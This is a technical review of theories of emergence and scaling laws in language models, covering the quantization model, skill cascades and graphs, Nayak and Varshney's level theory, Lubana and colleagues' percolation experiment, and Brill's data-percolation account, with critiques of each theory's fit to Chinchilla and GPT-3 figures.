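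Evidence from real models suggests that skills usually don't emerge before their prerequisites, but there are apparent exceptions. Liu and colleagues built some of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. A model may not break the task down as the researchers did, so these exceptions don't necessarily show that it skipped a prerequisite.

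### The quantization model

A model without a cascade can also produce sudden gains on single abilities alongside smooth overall progress. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides what a network must learn into "quanta", skills or pieces of knowledge that the network either has or lacks. In the basic model, predicting a token depends on at most one quantum. The network learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequency of the k-th is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

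After the network has learned n quanta, its excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta it hasn't learned, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If each quantum needs the same number of training examples, n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

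The exponent for parameters thus determines the exponent for data. From the original Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.34, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. The agreement is worse for Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, where the model predicts 0.26 and the fitted value is 0.37.

In the quantization model, each skill has its own threshold, and a skill that is half as frequent needs twice as much data. In the cascade, most skills are learned together, so the error averaged over all texts drops abruptly. Splitting the skills into subjects doesn't necessarily make this drop more gradual. Liao and colleagues find that when each text draws on two classes of skills, the thresholds for both classes coincide. But the average loss of language models falls smoothly, following the Chinchilla law. This is strong evidence against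 a single cascade across all of language, though the average could still hide cascades within small subjects that have their own texts.

### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues tested their model on small networks with artificial data. Each input was 100 bits plus a marker that selected one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to say whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Subtask frequencies followed a power law. With more parameters or data, the networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work in a neural network when the data have the right structure.

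Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens of real text. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Either most tokens depend on many quanta, or the learning is gradual. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

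They also looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens on which similar changes to the model's parameters would reduce the loss. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The prediction comes from an exponent of 0.083 for the total loss, but their model is about excess loss, for which the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 would predict a slope of −1.34. The measurement is weak support for their model because it is compatible with both slopes.

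*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the exponent for parameters but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, so real networks improve faster during training than the model predicts. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, which predicts equal exponents for both. This seems closer to published results, but the paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

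A smooth power law is poor evidence for quanta, because it may arise without discrete skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data-scaling exponent from measurable properties of text, including how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The prediction matches the measured exponents, especially for models with longer contexts.

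Michaud and colleagues also treat the quanta as independent, but say that a network of dependencies might be more realistic. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) keeps this assumption and analyses the parity subtasks mathematically. Michaud's later paper *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) calls independence one of the main limitations and adds combined subtasks, in which the network has to find the parity of two sets of bits together.

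In the most recent version, some skills are explicit prerequisites for others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that a network learns a skill earlier if more examples need it and if the skills it already has make the new one easier. They trained small networks on parity tasks, some of which built on others. When examples of the combined tasks were 1.1 times as common as those of the simpler ones, the networks learned the simpler tasks first. When they were 5 times as common, the networks learned most of the combined tasks first, probably through a direct shortcut. The order of learning therefore depends on how common the examples are as well as on how the skills build on each other. They also studied a small transformer that writes out numbers in English words, but they have not tested the framework on natural language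 or large models.

### How much the cascade's threshold depends on its premises

The cascade assumes that all skills are equally common. If instead a fifth of the skills account for four-fifths of the links, and c = 3, the recursion gives a test error of 0.89 at R = 0.3 and 0.56 at R = 0.4, because a cascade starts among the common skills well before R reaches 1. The rare skills are learned slowly, and at R = 1.2 the error is 0.27, compared with 0.12 for equal frequencies. Uneven frequencies therefore make the sharp fall in error earlier and smaller, with a slow decline after it. Real skills surely differ in frequency much more than this, which would make the cascade more like the quantization model.

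The threshold also depends on the assumption that texts with two or more unknown skills teach nothing. If one time in twenty a text explained a skill so clearly that the learner acquired it whatever else was unknown, the threshold for c = 5 would fall from 2.46 texts per skill to about 1.1. This sensitivity would make the threshold hard to predict for a real model even if someone could count the skills.

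Liao and colleagues mention that their theory does not account for partial learning. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually build internal features before they suddenly master a task, like the parity learner discussed on the blog Windows on Theory.

The model also assumes that one suitable text is enough to teach a skill. With the 10,000 skills in Arora and Goyal's example and c = 5, about 25,000 texts would then teach almost the whole language. Chinchilla was trained on the equivalent of 2.8 billion texts of 500 tokens each, so it would be near the threshold only if there were over a billion skills. Real models more plausibly need many texts for each skill, as the quantization model allows.

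The learner can also return to texts that it couldn't use before. If it saw each text only once, the share of unlearned skills would follow

dq/dR = −cq · exp(−cq)

and the error would fall continuously. With c = 5, it would take 6.8 texts per skill to bring the error down to 90%, and 8.4 to bring it down to 10%. The drop would still look sudden on a plot, but it would come at about three times the data that the learner needs when it can reread.

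The cascade model does not include the number of parameters. R was the same for all the GPT-3 models, so the cascade can't explain why the larger ones were so much better at addition. Liao and colleagues suggest that the number of skills a network can store may depend on its size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) similarly extends the quantization model with a formula in which parameters and unique training data jointly limit how many quanta a model learns. The formula implies that extra parameters help less when there is little unique text. Nobody has worked out an equivalent formula for the cascade.

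### Experiments on neural networks

Liao and colleagues solved the equations and, for a separate question about links among skills already learned, simulated random graphs, but they did not train a neural network. They consider a test on real language difficult and propose training small transformers on a simple artificial language with few skills, such as a basic programming language. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

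The closest evidence comes from the parity networks of Minniti and colleagues, and it goes against the strict rule. In one experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a part of its own with a part that all the tasks shared. On one task, the network learned the task's own part before the shared part. Its loss on that task fell to half a bit and stayed there until it learned the shared part. Liao and colleagues' learner could not have done this, because the examples contained two unknown skills.

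The network could make progress because the answer was 1 unless both parts were 1, so the answer was certain whenever the part it knew was 0. In the combined tasks of *On the creation of narrow AI*, the answer is the parity of both sets of bits, and a network that knows only one set can do no better than guess, so the one-unknown-skill rule is more plausible there. Ordinary text probably resembles the first case more often, since a reader who understands part of a passage can usually predict some of what follows.

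## Skills that become usable together once connected

In the cascade, a learner that knows every skill in a text understands the text. But a learner may know two skills and still be unable to use them together. Some network models therefore add links between skills, and in these models an ability appears when chains of shared texts connect most of the skills.

### The skill association graph

After their cascade has stopped, Liao and colleagues build such a network, which they call the skill association graph. Its nodes are the skills the learner has acquired, and a link joins two skills if they occur in the same training text. They suggest that a learner could use the graph to predict the next skill from those already present, much as a language model continues a prompt. This works poorly if the skills form many small clusters, so they ask when the graph has a giant component.

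An acquired skill occurs in cR texts on average, where c is the average number of skills per text and R is the number of texts per skill. Each of those texts contains c other skills on average, and the learner knows a share ζ of them. Each skill therefore leads to c²Rζ others, and chains of links can keep growing only if

c²Rζ > 1

This condition matters most for simple texts. With c = 1, the test error falls steadily, from 0.55 at R = 0.5 to 0.43 at R = 1, 0.29 at R = 1.5 and 0.17 at R = 2. These values show no abrupt change near R = 1.5, where the learner knows about two-thirds of the skills and the giant component forms. Before that point, the learner acquires skills, but they remain in small clusters.

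For complex texts, the learner acquires skills and the connections between them together, so linking is no obstacle. With c = 5, the learner knows about 23% of the skills just below the cascade's threshold and almost all of them just above it. Just below the threshold, c²Rζ is already about 14, so nearly all the known skills belong to the giant component.

Under Liao and colleagues' condition, the lowest threshold for a giant component is about 0.7 texts per skill, at c = 2.7. They report a minimum of 1.1 at c = 1.29, but that is the condition's threshold for somewhat less complex texts.

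The condition also assumes that the learner acquires each skill independently. But a known skill helps the learner acquire its neighbours in the same text, so known skills tend to be linked to each other. Liao and colleagues found that simulated graphs differed from the theory for c = 1 and c = 2, and attributed the difference to this assumption. Tracing the learning rule along the links, without assuming independence, gives a threshold of about R = 1.1 for c = 1, instead of 1.5.

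Crossing this threshold doesn't change the learner's test error, which depends only on which skills it knows. A theory of abilities therefore also needs a rule for what the links between skills make possible.

### Concepts, levels and links

Anuj Nayak and Lav Varshney propose such a rule in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024). In their theory, a model learns "concepts" from texts through the same cascade, and the number of concepts it can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. Skills are arranged in levels above the concepts, from basic to advanced, and each concept contributes to one skill on every level. The model acquires a skill when it has learned at least one of the skill's concepts and has all of the skill's prerequisite skills on the level below.

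Two skills on the same level are linked if the model has the prerequisites of both and enough different pairs of concepts, one from each skill, appear together in training texts. The minimum number of pairs, η, is larger on higher levels because Nayak and Varshney assume that advanced skills are harder to learn.

They then assume, without deriving it, that combining skills is transitive. If the training data contain enough texts that combine skill A with skill B, and enough that combine B with C, the model can also combine A with C. Applied repeatedly, this means the model can combine any two skills connected by a chain of links, however long. A new link can therefore let the model combine many pairs of skills besides the one it joins, and this produces the threshold.

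### Accuracy on a task that needs several skills

Suppose that a task requires m skills from one level. The model succeeds if a chain of links connects every pair of them, which is certain if all m belong to the giant component. If the giant component contains a share g of the level's skills, then

accuracy ≥ g^m

The skills could also lie together in a small cluster, but this is so unlikely in a large network that the bound is almost exact. Nayak and Varshney treat the links as random and independent, so g follows the random-graph formula. For a five-skill task, accuracy is zero at one link per skill, 0.797^5 = 0.32 at two and 0.941^5 = 0.74 at three.

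| Links per skill | Share in the giant component (g) | Accuracy, 5 skills | Accuracy, 10 skills | Accuracy, 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

This is the formula p^n with g in place of the per-step accuracy, but g is exactly zero until the threshold, so partial credit would not remove the flat stretch. For example, the share of skill pairs that a model can combine is g², which also stays at zero up to one link per skill. Nayak and Varshney accept Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that metrics can create jumps, but they maintain that the underlying ability to combine skills goes through a real transition.

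Tasks that require more skills become possible only slightly later. Accuracy reaches one half at 2.3 links per skill for a task that needs five skills, 2.9 for ten and 3.5 for twenty, so each doubling adds about 0.6 links per skill. When per-step accuracies multiply, each doubling of the steps halves the per-step error rate at which the model reaches a given accuracy. In Nayak and Varshney's theory, one task becomes possible much later than another mainly because its skills are on a higher level.

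### Why the jump is so steep

In their plots, accuracy on a task with skills from one level rises almost like a step. The giant component alone would produce a more gradual rise. For a task with five skills, accuracy would go from 10% to 90% as the number of links per skill rises from 1.6 to 4.0, which would take about 2.5 times as much text if one shared text were enough for a link.

Accuracy rises steeply because each link requires many co-occurrences. For example, suppose that a level has 1,000 skills and that a link requires 20 co-occurrences. When skills average one link each, about one pair in a thousand has reached 20. If the counts vary randomly around the same average for all pairs, this happens when that average is about 9. A slightly higher average brings many more pairs to 20, so the rise from 10% to 90% accuracy takes less than 10% more text.

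This depends on all pairs being equally likely to occur together. If a few combinations are very common and most are rare, as Wei, Du and colleagues say is true of real skill combinations, then pairs pass the threshold of 20 at very different times. The number of links would grow gradually, which would smooth out the step.

### Tasks that mix levels

Real accuracy curves are smoother than a single step, and Nayak and Varshney attribute this to tasks that draw on skills from several levels. Overall accuracy on such a task is the average of the levels' accuracy curves, weighted by the share of questions that need each level. Because accuracy jumps at a different scale for each level, the average rises in many small steps.

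The example has 100 levels, and the questions mostly need skills from around level 50. The required number of co-occurrences grows exponentially with level, from about 1 at the lowest to about 1,100 at the highest. The middle 80% of the questions come from levels 44 to 56, and level 56 needs roughly three times as much text as level 44. Overall accuracy therefore rises from 10% to 90% as the amount of text roughly triples.

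When a task needs skills from widely separated levels, accuracy stops rising while links form on the levels in between. In one example, 40% of the questions centre on level 20, 40% on level 60 and 20% on level 95. Accuracy rises to about 40% and stays there until the links on the levels near 60 form, then rises to about 80% and stalls again. With the values used, the stall at 40% lasts for roughly a twentyfold increase in text. Because the model's size grows in proportion to the text, this requires about a 400-fold increase in computation.

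### Whether a plateau is a sign of later jumps

Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau indicates that one or more further jumps are possible as models grow. Their theory implies the stronger claim that a plateau below 100% always ends if scaling continues, because every level has a finite threshold. This follows from the assumption that more of the same training will connect the skills needed for the remaining questions.

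Accuracy on a real test can also stop rising because some questions have wrong answer keys or need facts that the training text doesn't contain. A curve that is flat at 40% for these reasons looks the same as one that is flat before a jump. So a plateau is weak evidence that a jump is coming, although it is a good reason not to assume that progress has ended. It is also little help in predicting when a jump would come, because the length of the stall depends on the distance to the next group of levels, which nobody knows in advance.

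The questions a model fails would be more informative than the curve. If the theory is right, a model on a plateau passes nearly all the questions that need only lower-level skills and fails nearly all the others. A developer could test this by sorting the questions by the skills they seem to require. If failures on the plateau were spread evenly over easy and hard questions, that would count against the theory.

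### Whether combining skills is transitive

Transitivity is plausible when B can serve as a step between A and C. A model that can translate French into English and English into Swahili can translate French into Swahili by going through English.

The assumption that two skills become usable together because each has been combined with a third is much less plausible when the third skill merely accompanies them. For example, a model may have read stories that avoid the letter "e" and stories that quote exact legal definitions. Storytelling links these two skills in the graph, but it doesn't help the model write an exact legal definition without the letter "e". To do that, the model has to replace words like "negligence" and "lease" without changing the meaning, and neither kind of story shows how.

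Very common skills are a further problem. Nearly every kind of text requires working out what a pronoun refers to, so under the premise this one skill would connect all the others on its level. A model could combine irony with arithmetic as soon as it had seen each of them often enough alongside pronouns, and there would be no threshold at one link per skill. The theory therefore works only if transitivity holds along chains of ordinary skills but fails for the most common ones, and it doesn't explain the difference.

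The threshold also relies on long chains. With 1,000 skills and two links per skill, a typical chain between two skills in the giant component has about ten links, so the model must apply the premise nine times. If each application independently worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work 39% of the time.

Suppose instead that transitivity works only once, so that a model can combine two skills only if both are linked to a third. With n skills and d links per skill, the chance that two skills share such a link is about 1 − exp(−d²/n). Half of all pairs become combinable at about 26 links per skill if there are 1,000 skills, and at about 83 if there are 10,000. The threshold at one link per skill disappears. Accuracy instead rises gradually, and the number of links per skill at which it rises depends on the total number of skills, which nobody knows.

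Some evidence from language models goes against the premise. The "compositionality gap" on two-hop questions is related, but it concerns facts rather than skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives a more direct test, in which models learned skills, including simple operations on digits, as separate small blocks of parameters. When a model had to apply two of these skills in a single call, its mean accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with 88.2% to 100% in two successive calls. Training a skill together with others improved its combination mainly with the blocks used in that training, whereas transitivity would predict a wider benefit.

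*Skill Neologisms*, by contrast, reports that a model could combine skills it had learned separately. In both papers, the skills were added after the model's main training. They may behave differently from skills a model learns from trillions of words, so neither result settles the question for ordinary training.

### Constants set by hand and the comparison with Chinchilla

Nayak and Varshney chose the numbers behind their accuracy curves by hand, including the 100 levels, the 1,000 skills on each level, the growth of η and the mix of levels in each task. The number of prerequisites per skill is the base-2 logarithm of its level, and each task needs two to seven skills. Nayak and Varshney don't compare the curves with a real model's accuracy, so their account of jumps and plateaus only illustrates what the theory can produce.

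They compare the theory with Chinchilla's size and training data. The theory implies that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion as the computing budget grows, which agrees with the practical recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues. The cascade stalls if there are too few texts per concept, and the developer wastes computation on unneeded text if there are too many, so the best number of texts per concept is just above the cascade's threshold at any budget. This result is an advance on Arora and Goyal, who had to assume the scaling law.

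The match to Chinchilla's numbers is less impressive. Nayak and Varshney use 200,000 parameters per concept and 800,000 tokens per text, the length of a very long novel. They also use six concepts per text, at which the cascade needs about 4.5 texts per concept. This works out to 18 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20, but texts half as long would have given 9 tokens per parameter. The comparison covers a single computing budget, which already fixes the product of model size and amount of training text, so the theory only had to match their ratio.

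The same constants give wrong results for models trained at other ratios. OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models on about 300 billion tokens, or 375,000 of these texts. The 13-billion-parameter model has room for 65,000 concepts, which gives it 5.8 texts per concept, enough for the cascade to finish. The 175-billion-parameter model has room for 875,000 concepts but only 0.43 texts for each. Its cascade would stall almost at once, leaving it with fewer than 6,000 concepts, yet it actually performed far better than the smaller model.

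The links between skills don't explain GPT-3's gains either. A text with six concepts contains about 18 pairs, whatever the size of the model. The number of co-occurrences therefore depends almost entirely on the amount of text, which was the same for every GPT-3 model. The theory might still explain the gains if larger models learned more concepts from each text, but Nayak and Varshney keep the number of concepts per text fixed.

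They also derive a lower bound on excess loss and plot it against the loss predicted by the Chinchilla law. They take the gap between the two to mean that theorists could tighten the bound or that better architectures could beat current ones. A bound that lies below the data is consistent with the theory, but also with many other theories.

A peer-reviewed version of *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* appeared in a signal-processing journal in 2025. Its abstract is the same as the 2024 workshop paper's and mentions no new tests. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney apply the graph to models that reason before they answer. A skill now counts as acquired only if the model has learned a minimum number of its concepts, and each level still has its own random graph and giant component. *The Information Lattice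 Transform* (Varshney, 2025), a set of lecture slides, describes the reasoning as a random search over the skill graph that the model formed in training. According to the slides, the best balance between training data and parameters then also depends, logarithmically, on the share of all computation used to answer questions.

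## Percolation on pairs of entities and properties

Nayak and Varshney's theory depends on numbers of skills and links that nobody can observe in a real language. Lubana and colleagues invented a language in which they knew every node and possible link, and trained a small transformer on it. This let them compare a predicted threshold with the behaviour of a trained network, which had not been done for the theories of cascades and linked skills.

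### A definition with three conditions

Their definition of emergence is narrower than the usual one. They call an ability emergent, as data, parameters or computation grow, if it meets three conditions:

- performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires the ability
- several tasks improve discontinuously at the same time
- the model learns a regularity in the process that generates the data, and the jump in the ability coincides with learning it.

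They define "regularity" only informally, as anything that makes other tasks easier once the model has learned it, such as the syntax of a language. GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition meets only the first condition, unless someone finds other tasks that jumped with it and a regularity they share.

The definition is based on an idea from physics. When a liquid freezes, its molecules settle into a regular pattern and several of its properties change together. Physicists track such a change with an order parameter, a quantity that measures the pattern itself. Lubana and colleagues want similar measures for neural networks, so that a developer who sees a model learning a regularity can expect it to improve soon at the tasks that depend on that regularity.

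In their 2024 preprint, Lubana and colleagues wrote "nonlinear" where the conference version has "discontinuous". They also required the regularity to be instrumental to the ability, while the conference version requires only a correlation. "Nonlinear" suits the results better, because the score that their percolation theory addresses changes slope but doesn't jump.

### The language and the training

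The language has a grammar that produces patterns such as "adjective, subject, adverb, verb, preposition, object". It also has rules about which words fit together, called type constraints. These play the role of common sense in English, where a man can walk but a telephone can't. The words are only labels, such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496".

The basic version has 900 entities (the subjects and objects of sentences) and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten non-overlapping classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Every property of a class is valid for every entity in it, but each entity appears in the training text with only 15% of its class's properties, or about 270. The other 85% of valid pairs are missing from the text, so the model can treat them as valid only by inferring which entities and properties belong to the same class.

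Four-fifths of the training examples were ordinary sentences, which taught the model to generate text freely. A tenth asked it to put the shuffled words of a sentence back in order, and the remaining tenth asked it to write a sentence containing given words. The model was a GPT-type transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer. It trained for up to 100,000 steps on 128 new examples per step. Since examples almost never repeated, the number of steps measures the amount of data. Most results are averages over three runs.

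### Grammar, then verbs, then descriptions

The model learned the rules in a fixed order. After about 100 steps, it was producing grammatical sentences. Its partial-credit score for unscrambling began to improve at the same point, although it still did poorly on the task as a whole.

At around 1,000 training steps, when its grammar score reached its maximum, the model learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs. Its score on these rules rose from almost zero to nearly perfect. The loss also dropped, and soon afterwards the model improved on unscrambling and on writing sentences from given words. Most of this improvement came from sentences built around a verb, which the model could handle without having learned which descriptions fit which entities.

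On descriptions, the model's accuracy was at first only slightly above 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. It stayed almost flat for a while, then rose to 30–35%, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The rise began between 1,000 and 7,000 steps, depending on the number of properties. Shortly afterwards, unscrambling and conditional writing improved again, and their loss fell slightly.

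The loss for individual tasks dropped suddenly at the same points, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the only source of these jumps. The total loss was much smoother.

Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise in scores on descriptions as a change from memorising pairs to inferring new ones. They estimate that a model that only memorised would score about 15% after 10,000 steps, which is 10% from guessing plus the 5% of valid pairs it would have stored by then. (Their printed formula uses a maximum, but the argument requires a minimum.) By the same reasoning, even a model that had memorised every pair in the training text would score only about 25%, and the real model scored higher.

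However, a model could score 100% in free generation by repeating a few memorised pairs, because it chooses the entity and the property itself. A comparison of likelihoods is better evidence. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to sentences with pairs from the training text, sentences with any valid pair, and sentences with pairs from the wrong classes. Sentences with valid pairs were almost as probable as those with training pairs, and wrong-class sentences were far less probable. Some of the wrong-class sentences also broke the rules about verbs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from descriptions.

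### How a path lets a learner infer a new pair

The theory treats entities and properties as the two sides of a network, and links an entity to a property when they appear together in a sentence. Suppose the training text mentions a man who walks, a man who is stoic, a lawyer who walks and a telephone that rings, but never a stoic lawyer. A path leads from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic", so a learner that follows such paths can infer that lawyers may be stoic. No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring", so the learner cannot infer that lawyers may ring.

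Lubana and colleagues write this as a matrix D, with a row for each entity, a column for each property and a 1 for each pair seen. The product DDᵀD has a positive entry wherever a path of at most three links joins an entity to a property, and each further multiplication by DDᵀ extends the paths by two links. With unlimited steps, the learner can infer exactly the pairs in which the entity and property lie in the same cluster. Once a class has a giant component that covers most of its entities and properties, the learner can infer most of the pairs in that class.

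The threshold follows from asking when chains of links keep growing. Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties and p the share of possible pairs that the model has seen. An entity has p|K| links on average, and each of those properties leads to about p|E| other entities. Chains keep growing only if the product of these two numbers is greater than 1, so the threshold is

p = 1/√(|E||K|)

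There are |E||K| possible pairs, so this share amounts to √(|E||K|) pairs.

For one class, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is √(90 × 1,800), or about 400 of the 162,000 valid pairs (0.25%). All ten classes together need about 4,000 pairs, which is also the square root of 900 × 18,000. This total is the same for any number of equal classes, so changing the number of classes shouldn't move the transition. When Lubana and colleagues used two classes instead of ten, the model learned the rules in the same order, though the stages were less distinct.

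The table shows how the giant component of one class grows, calculated from the random-graph equations for a network with two sides.

| Different pairs seen | Share of valid pairs seen | Entities in the giant component | Properties in the giant component | Pairs that a path joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.37% | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 800 | 0.50% | 96% | 35% | 33% |
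| 1,200 | 0.75% | nearly 100% | 49% | 49% |
| 4,000 | 2.5% | 100% | 89% | 89% |

The entities join quickly because each has many links, while the properties join slowly because there are twenty times as many of them. At the threshold, four-fifths of the properties have not yet appeared, so no path can reach them.

The theory predicts that the number of sentences needed grows with the square root of |K| only for the onset of the ability. Half of all pairs do not become inferable until about half of the properties have appeared, which takes a number of sentences proportional to |K| itself.

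### The test of the shift

Lubana and colleagues kept 900 entities and varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. This increases √|K| by a factor of 1.6, so the transition should come 1.6 times later in the largest language than in the smallest. When they plotted each score against the number of steps divided by √|K|, the points at which the model began to improve on descriptions lined up. The probability it gave to a valid description when completing a sentence lined up in the same way. The number of properties did not affect when the model learned grammar and the rules for verbs, as expected if these are separate regularities.

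The theory successfully predicted how far the threshold would shift between tasks in a trained network, without needing the threshold's value. The evidence is limited, however, because the range is narrow and the onset of a slow rise is hard to locate exactly. The theory also predicts that doubling the number of entities should delay the transition by a factor of 1.4. Testing this would be an independent check, but the main comparison varies only |K|.

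Other mechanisms could give the same square-root scaling. The 2024 preprint notes that the detection threshold for recovering hidden groups in a network scales the same way. Below that threshold, the links contain too little information for any method to reveal the groups. A model might therefore improve because the data have become informative enough, without following paths from one pair to another. The conference version omits this remark from its account of the theory.

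Unscrambling doesn't fit this pattern, because the point at which the model began to unscramble descriptive sentences scaled as |K|^1.5 and so came about four times later in the largest language than in the smallest. The researchers expected some delay, since the model also has to learn how to unscramble, but they have no explanation for the exponent. According to the preprint, doubling the number of entities to 1,800 raised the exponent for unscrambling to nearly 2 but left the exponent for descriptions at 0.5.

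Counting the pairs seen, whether as links in a network or as memorised facts, cannot produce an exponent of 1.5 or 2. With a fixed number of entities, the number of valid pairs grows in proportion to |K|, so even a model that had to see every pair several times would need data that grows only slightly faster than |K|. The theory therefore predicts the shift for the rule itself but not for the task that depends on it, and developers usually care about the task.

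### Whether the transition comes at the predicted point

The scaling test cancels out the constant in front of √(|E||K|), but the researchers' estimate of the score from memorising can be used to check it. They assume that a quarter of the sentences describe an entity, so the model sees about 32 pairs per step, or 3.2 per class. A class then passes the threshold of 400 pairs after about 130 steps, when the model has only just learned the grammar. Their published grammar rules imply about two descriptions for every three sentences, which would bring the threshold forward to about 50 steps.

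The score on descriptions began to rise much later, after 1,000 to 7,000 steps. By step 1,000 the model had been trained on about 3,000 different pairs per class, seven times the threshold. By step 10,000 it had been trained on nearly 18,000, or 11% of the valid pairs, while the threshold is 0.25%. To allow for imperfect memory, the researchers assume that the model stores a pair only after training on it four times. By their count, it had still stored about 8,000 pairs per class by step 10,000, twenty times as many as the theory requires.

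The curve is also lower than predicted. With 4,000 pairs, 89% of the class should be reachable, but the model's score on descriptions rose only to 30–35%.

The percolation threshold may be only the minimum amount of data that a learner relying on paths needs to generalise, and a real network may need much more. If the network needs a fixed multiple of the minimum, the square-root scaling still holds. But the theory gives no reason to expect a fixed multiple, and more specific explanations of why the network needs more data change the exponent.

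One such explanation is that a pair becomes a link only after the model has seen it four times. Sightings are random, so some pairs reach four long before others. A class would then have its 400 links after about 7,300 steps, which is close to the observed timing. But the number of pairs seen four times grows very steeply with training, and the transition time would scale as roughly |K|^0.85 instead of |K|^0.5. It would increase by a factor of 2.3 from the smallest language to the largest, instead of 1.6.

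Another possibility is that the network can't follow long paths. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is exact only for unlimited inference steps. If the model can use only paths of up to three links, as in the stoic lawyer example, half of all pairs become inferable at about 2,900 pairs per class, which the model has seen after nearly 1,000 training steps. This is also near the observed range, but the halfway point would scale as |K| to the power of about 0.7.

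Each of these changes improves the timing but ruins the agreement with the square root. The experiment therefore supports a rule for how the transition shifts, but the explanation of where it occurs is still incomplete.

### Classes that overlap

Paths give reliable inferences in this language because the classes share no entities or properties, so every path stays within one class. But natural categories overlap. For example, men and buildings can both be tall, and buildings can have ten floors, so a path leads from "man" through "tall" and "building" to "has ten floors". In a network built from ordinary text, a giant component would connect almost all entities and properties, and a learner that treated every path as a valid inference would accept nonsensical claims.

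A learner of real language would have to weigh how many properties two entities share, a task closer to detecting hidden groups than to percolation. The detection threshold depends on how distinct the groups are, and the artificial language makes them as distinct as possible.

### Percolation in the data

The theories cited so far use percolation to describe what a learner can do as it sees more data or grows larger. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) applies percolation to the data, to explain scaling laws instead of jumps.

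Brill treats every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both. A language model needs different functions for writing sonnets, writing Python code and choosing chess moves, so the inputs fall into clusters, each with its own function. The links look random because the format of the input, such as the letters of a word, has little to do with the structure of the task. Brill says the assumption of randomness fails for algorithmic tasks in which the symbols directly mirror the mathematics, such as the parity tasks of Michaud and colleagues.

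Let p be the share of neighbouring pairs of points that are linked. If p is below the percolation threshold, the data consist of many separate clusters. Above the threshold, one cluster dominates, and the model must approximate a single complicated function. The error then falls slowly as scale increases, with an exponent inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. Brill identifies this regime with an earlier theory by Sharma and Kaplan, in which networks fit a smooth surface. He identifies the separate clusters with the quanta of Michaud and colleagues.

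Brill suggests that people choose to train on data that lie near the threshold, although nothing in the theory pushes the data there. Data far below the threshold look random, so a model can only memorise them. Far above it, every answer depends on many dimensions at once, which makes learning extremely inefficient.

The exponents come from the sizes of the clusters. At the threshold, on a grid with six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2). Brill derives from this that the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to 1/k², and that learning a cluster reduces the loss in proportion to the cluster's size. The loss that remains after a model has learned the n largest clusters is then proportional to 1/n, which gives an exponent of 1 for the model's capacity and 1/2 for the amount of data. Brill's theory fixes the constant α at 1, whereas the corresponding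 constant is a free parameter in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues.

These exponents hold if the functions on the clusters are easy enough to learn. Otherwise, the error within each cluster limits progress. That error falls with an exponent c/D, where c depends on the type of model and D is the dimension of a cluster, which is 4 at the threshold. For common networks that compute piecewise linear functions, c is at least 4, so c/D is at least about 1, which is just enough for the exponent of 1 to start to apply.

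| Scaling exponent | Brill's prediction | Original Chinchilla fit | Besiroglu and colleagues' refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1, or 0.39 if capacity grows with the network's width | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Training data | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The theory gives two predictions for the parameter exponent because it is stated in terms of independent degrees of freedom, and nobody knows how many of these a parameter provides. The lower prediction, 0.39, comes from Brill's finding that the width of the Chinchilla models grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.387. Because the theory allows both 1 and 0.39, it is hard to refute with a measured value of 0.35. The prediction for data is clearer, and it is higher than both measurements. Brill takes the gap to mean that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from data, but it could equally mean that the theory is wrong.

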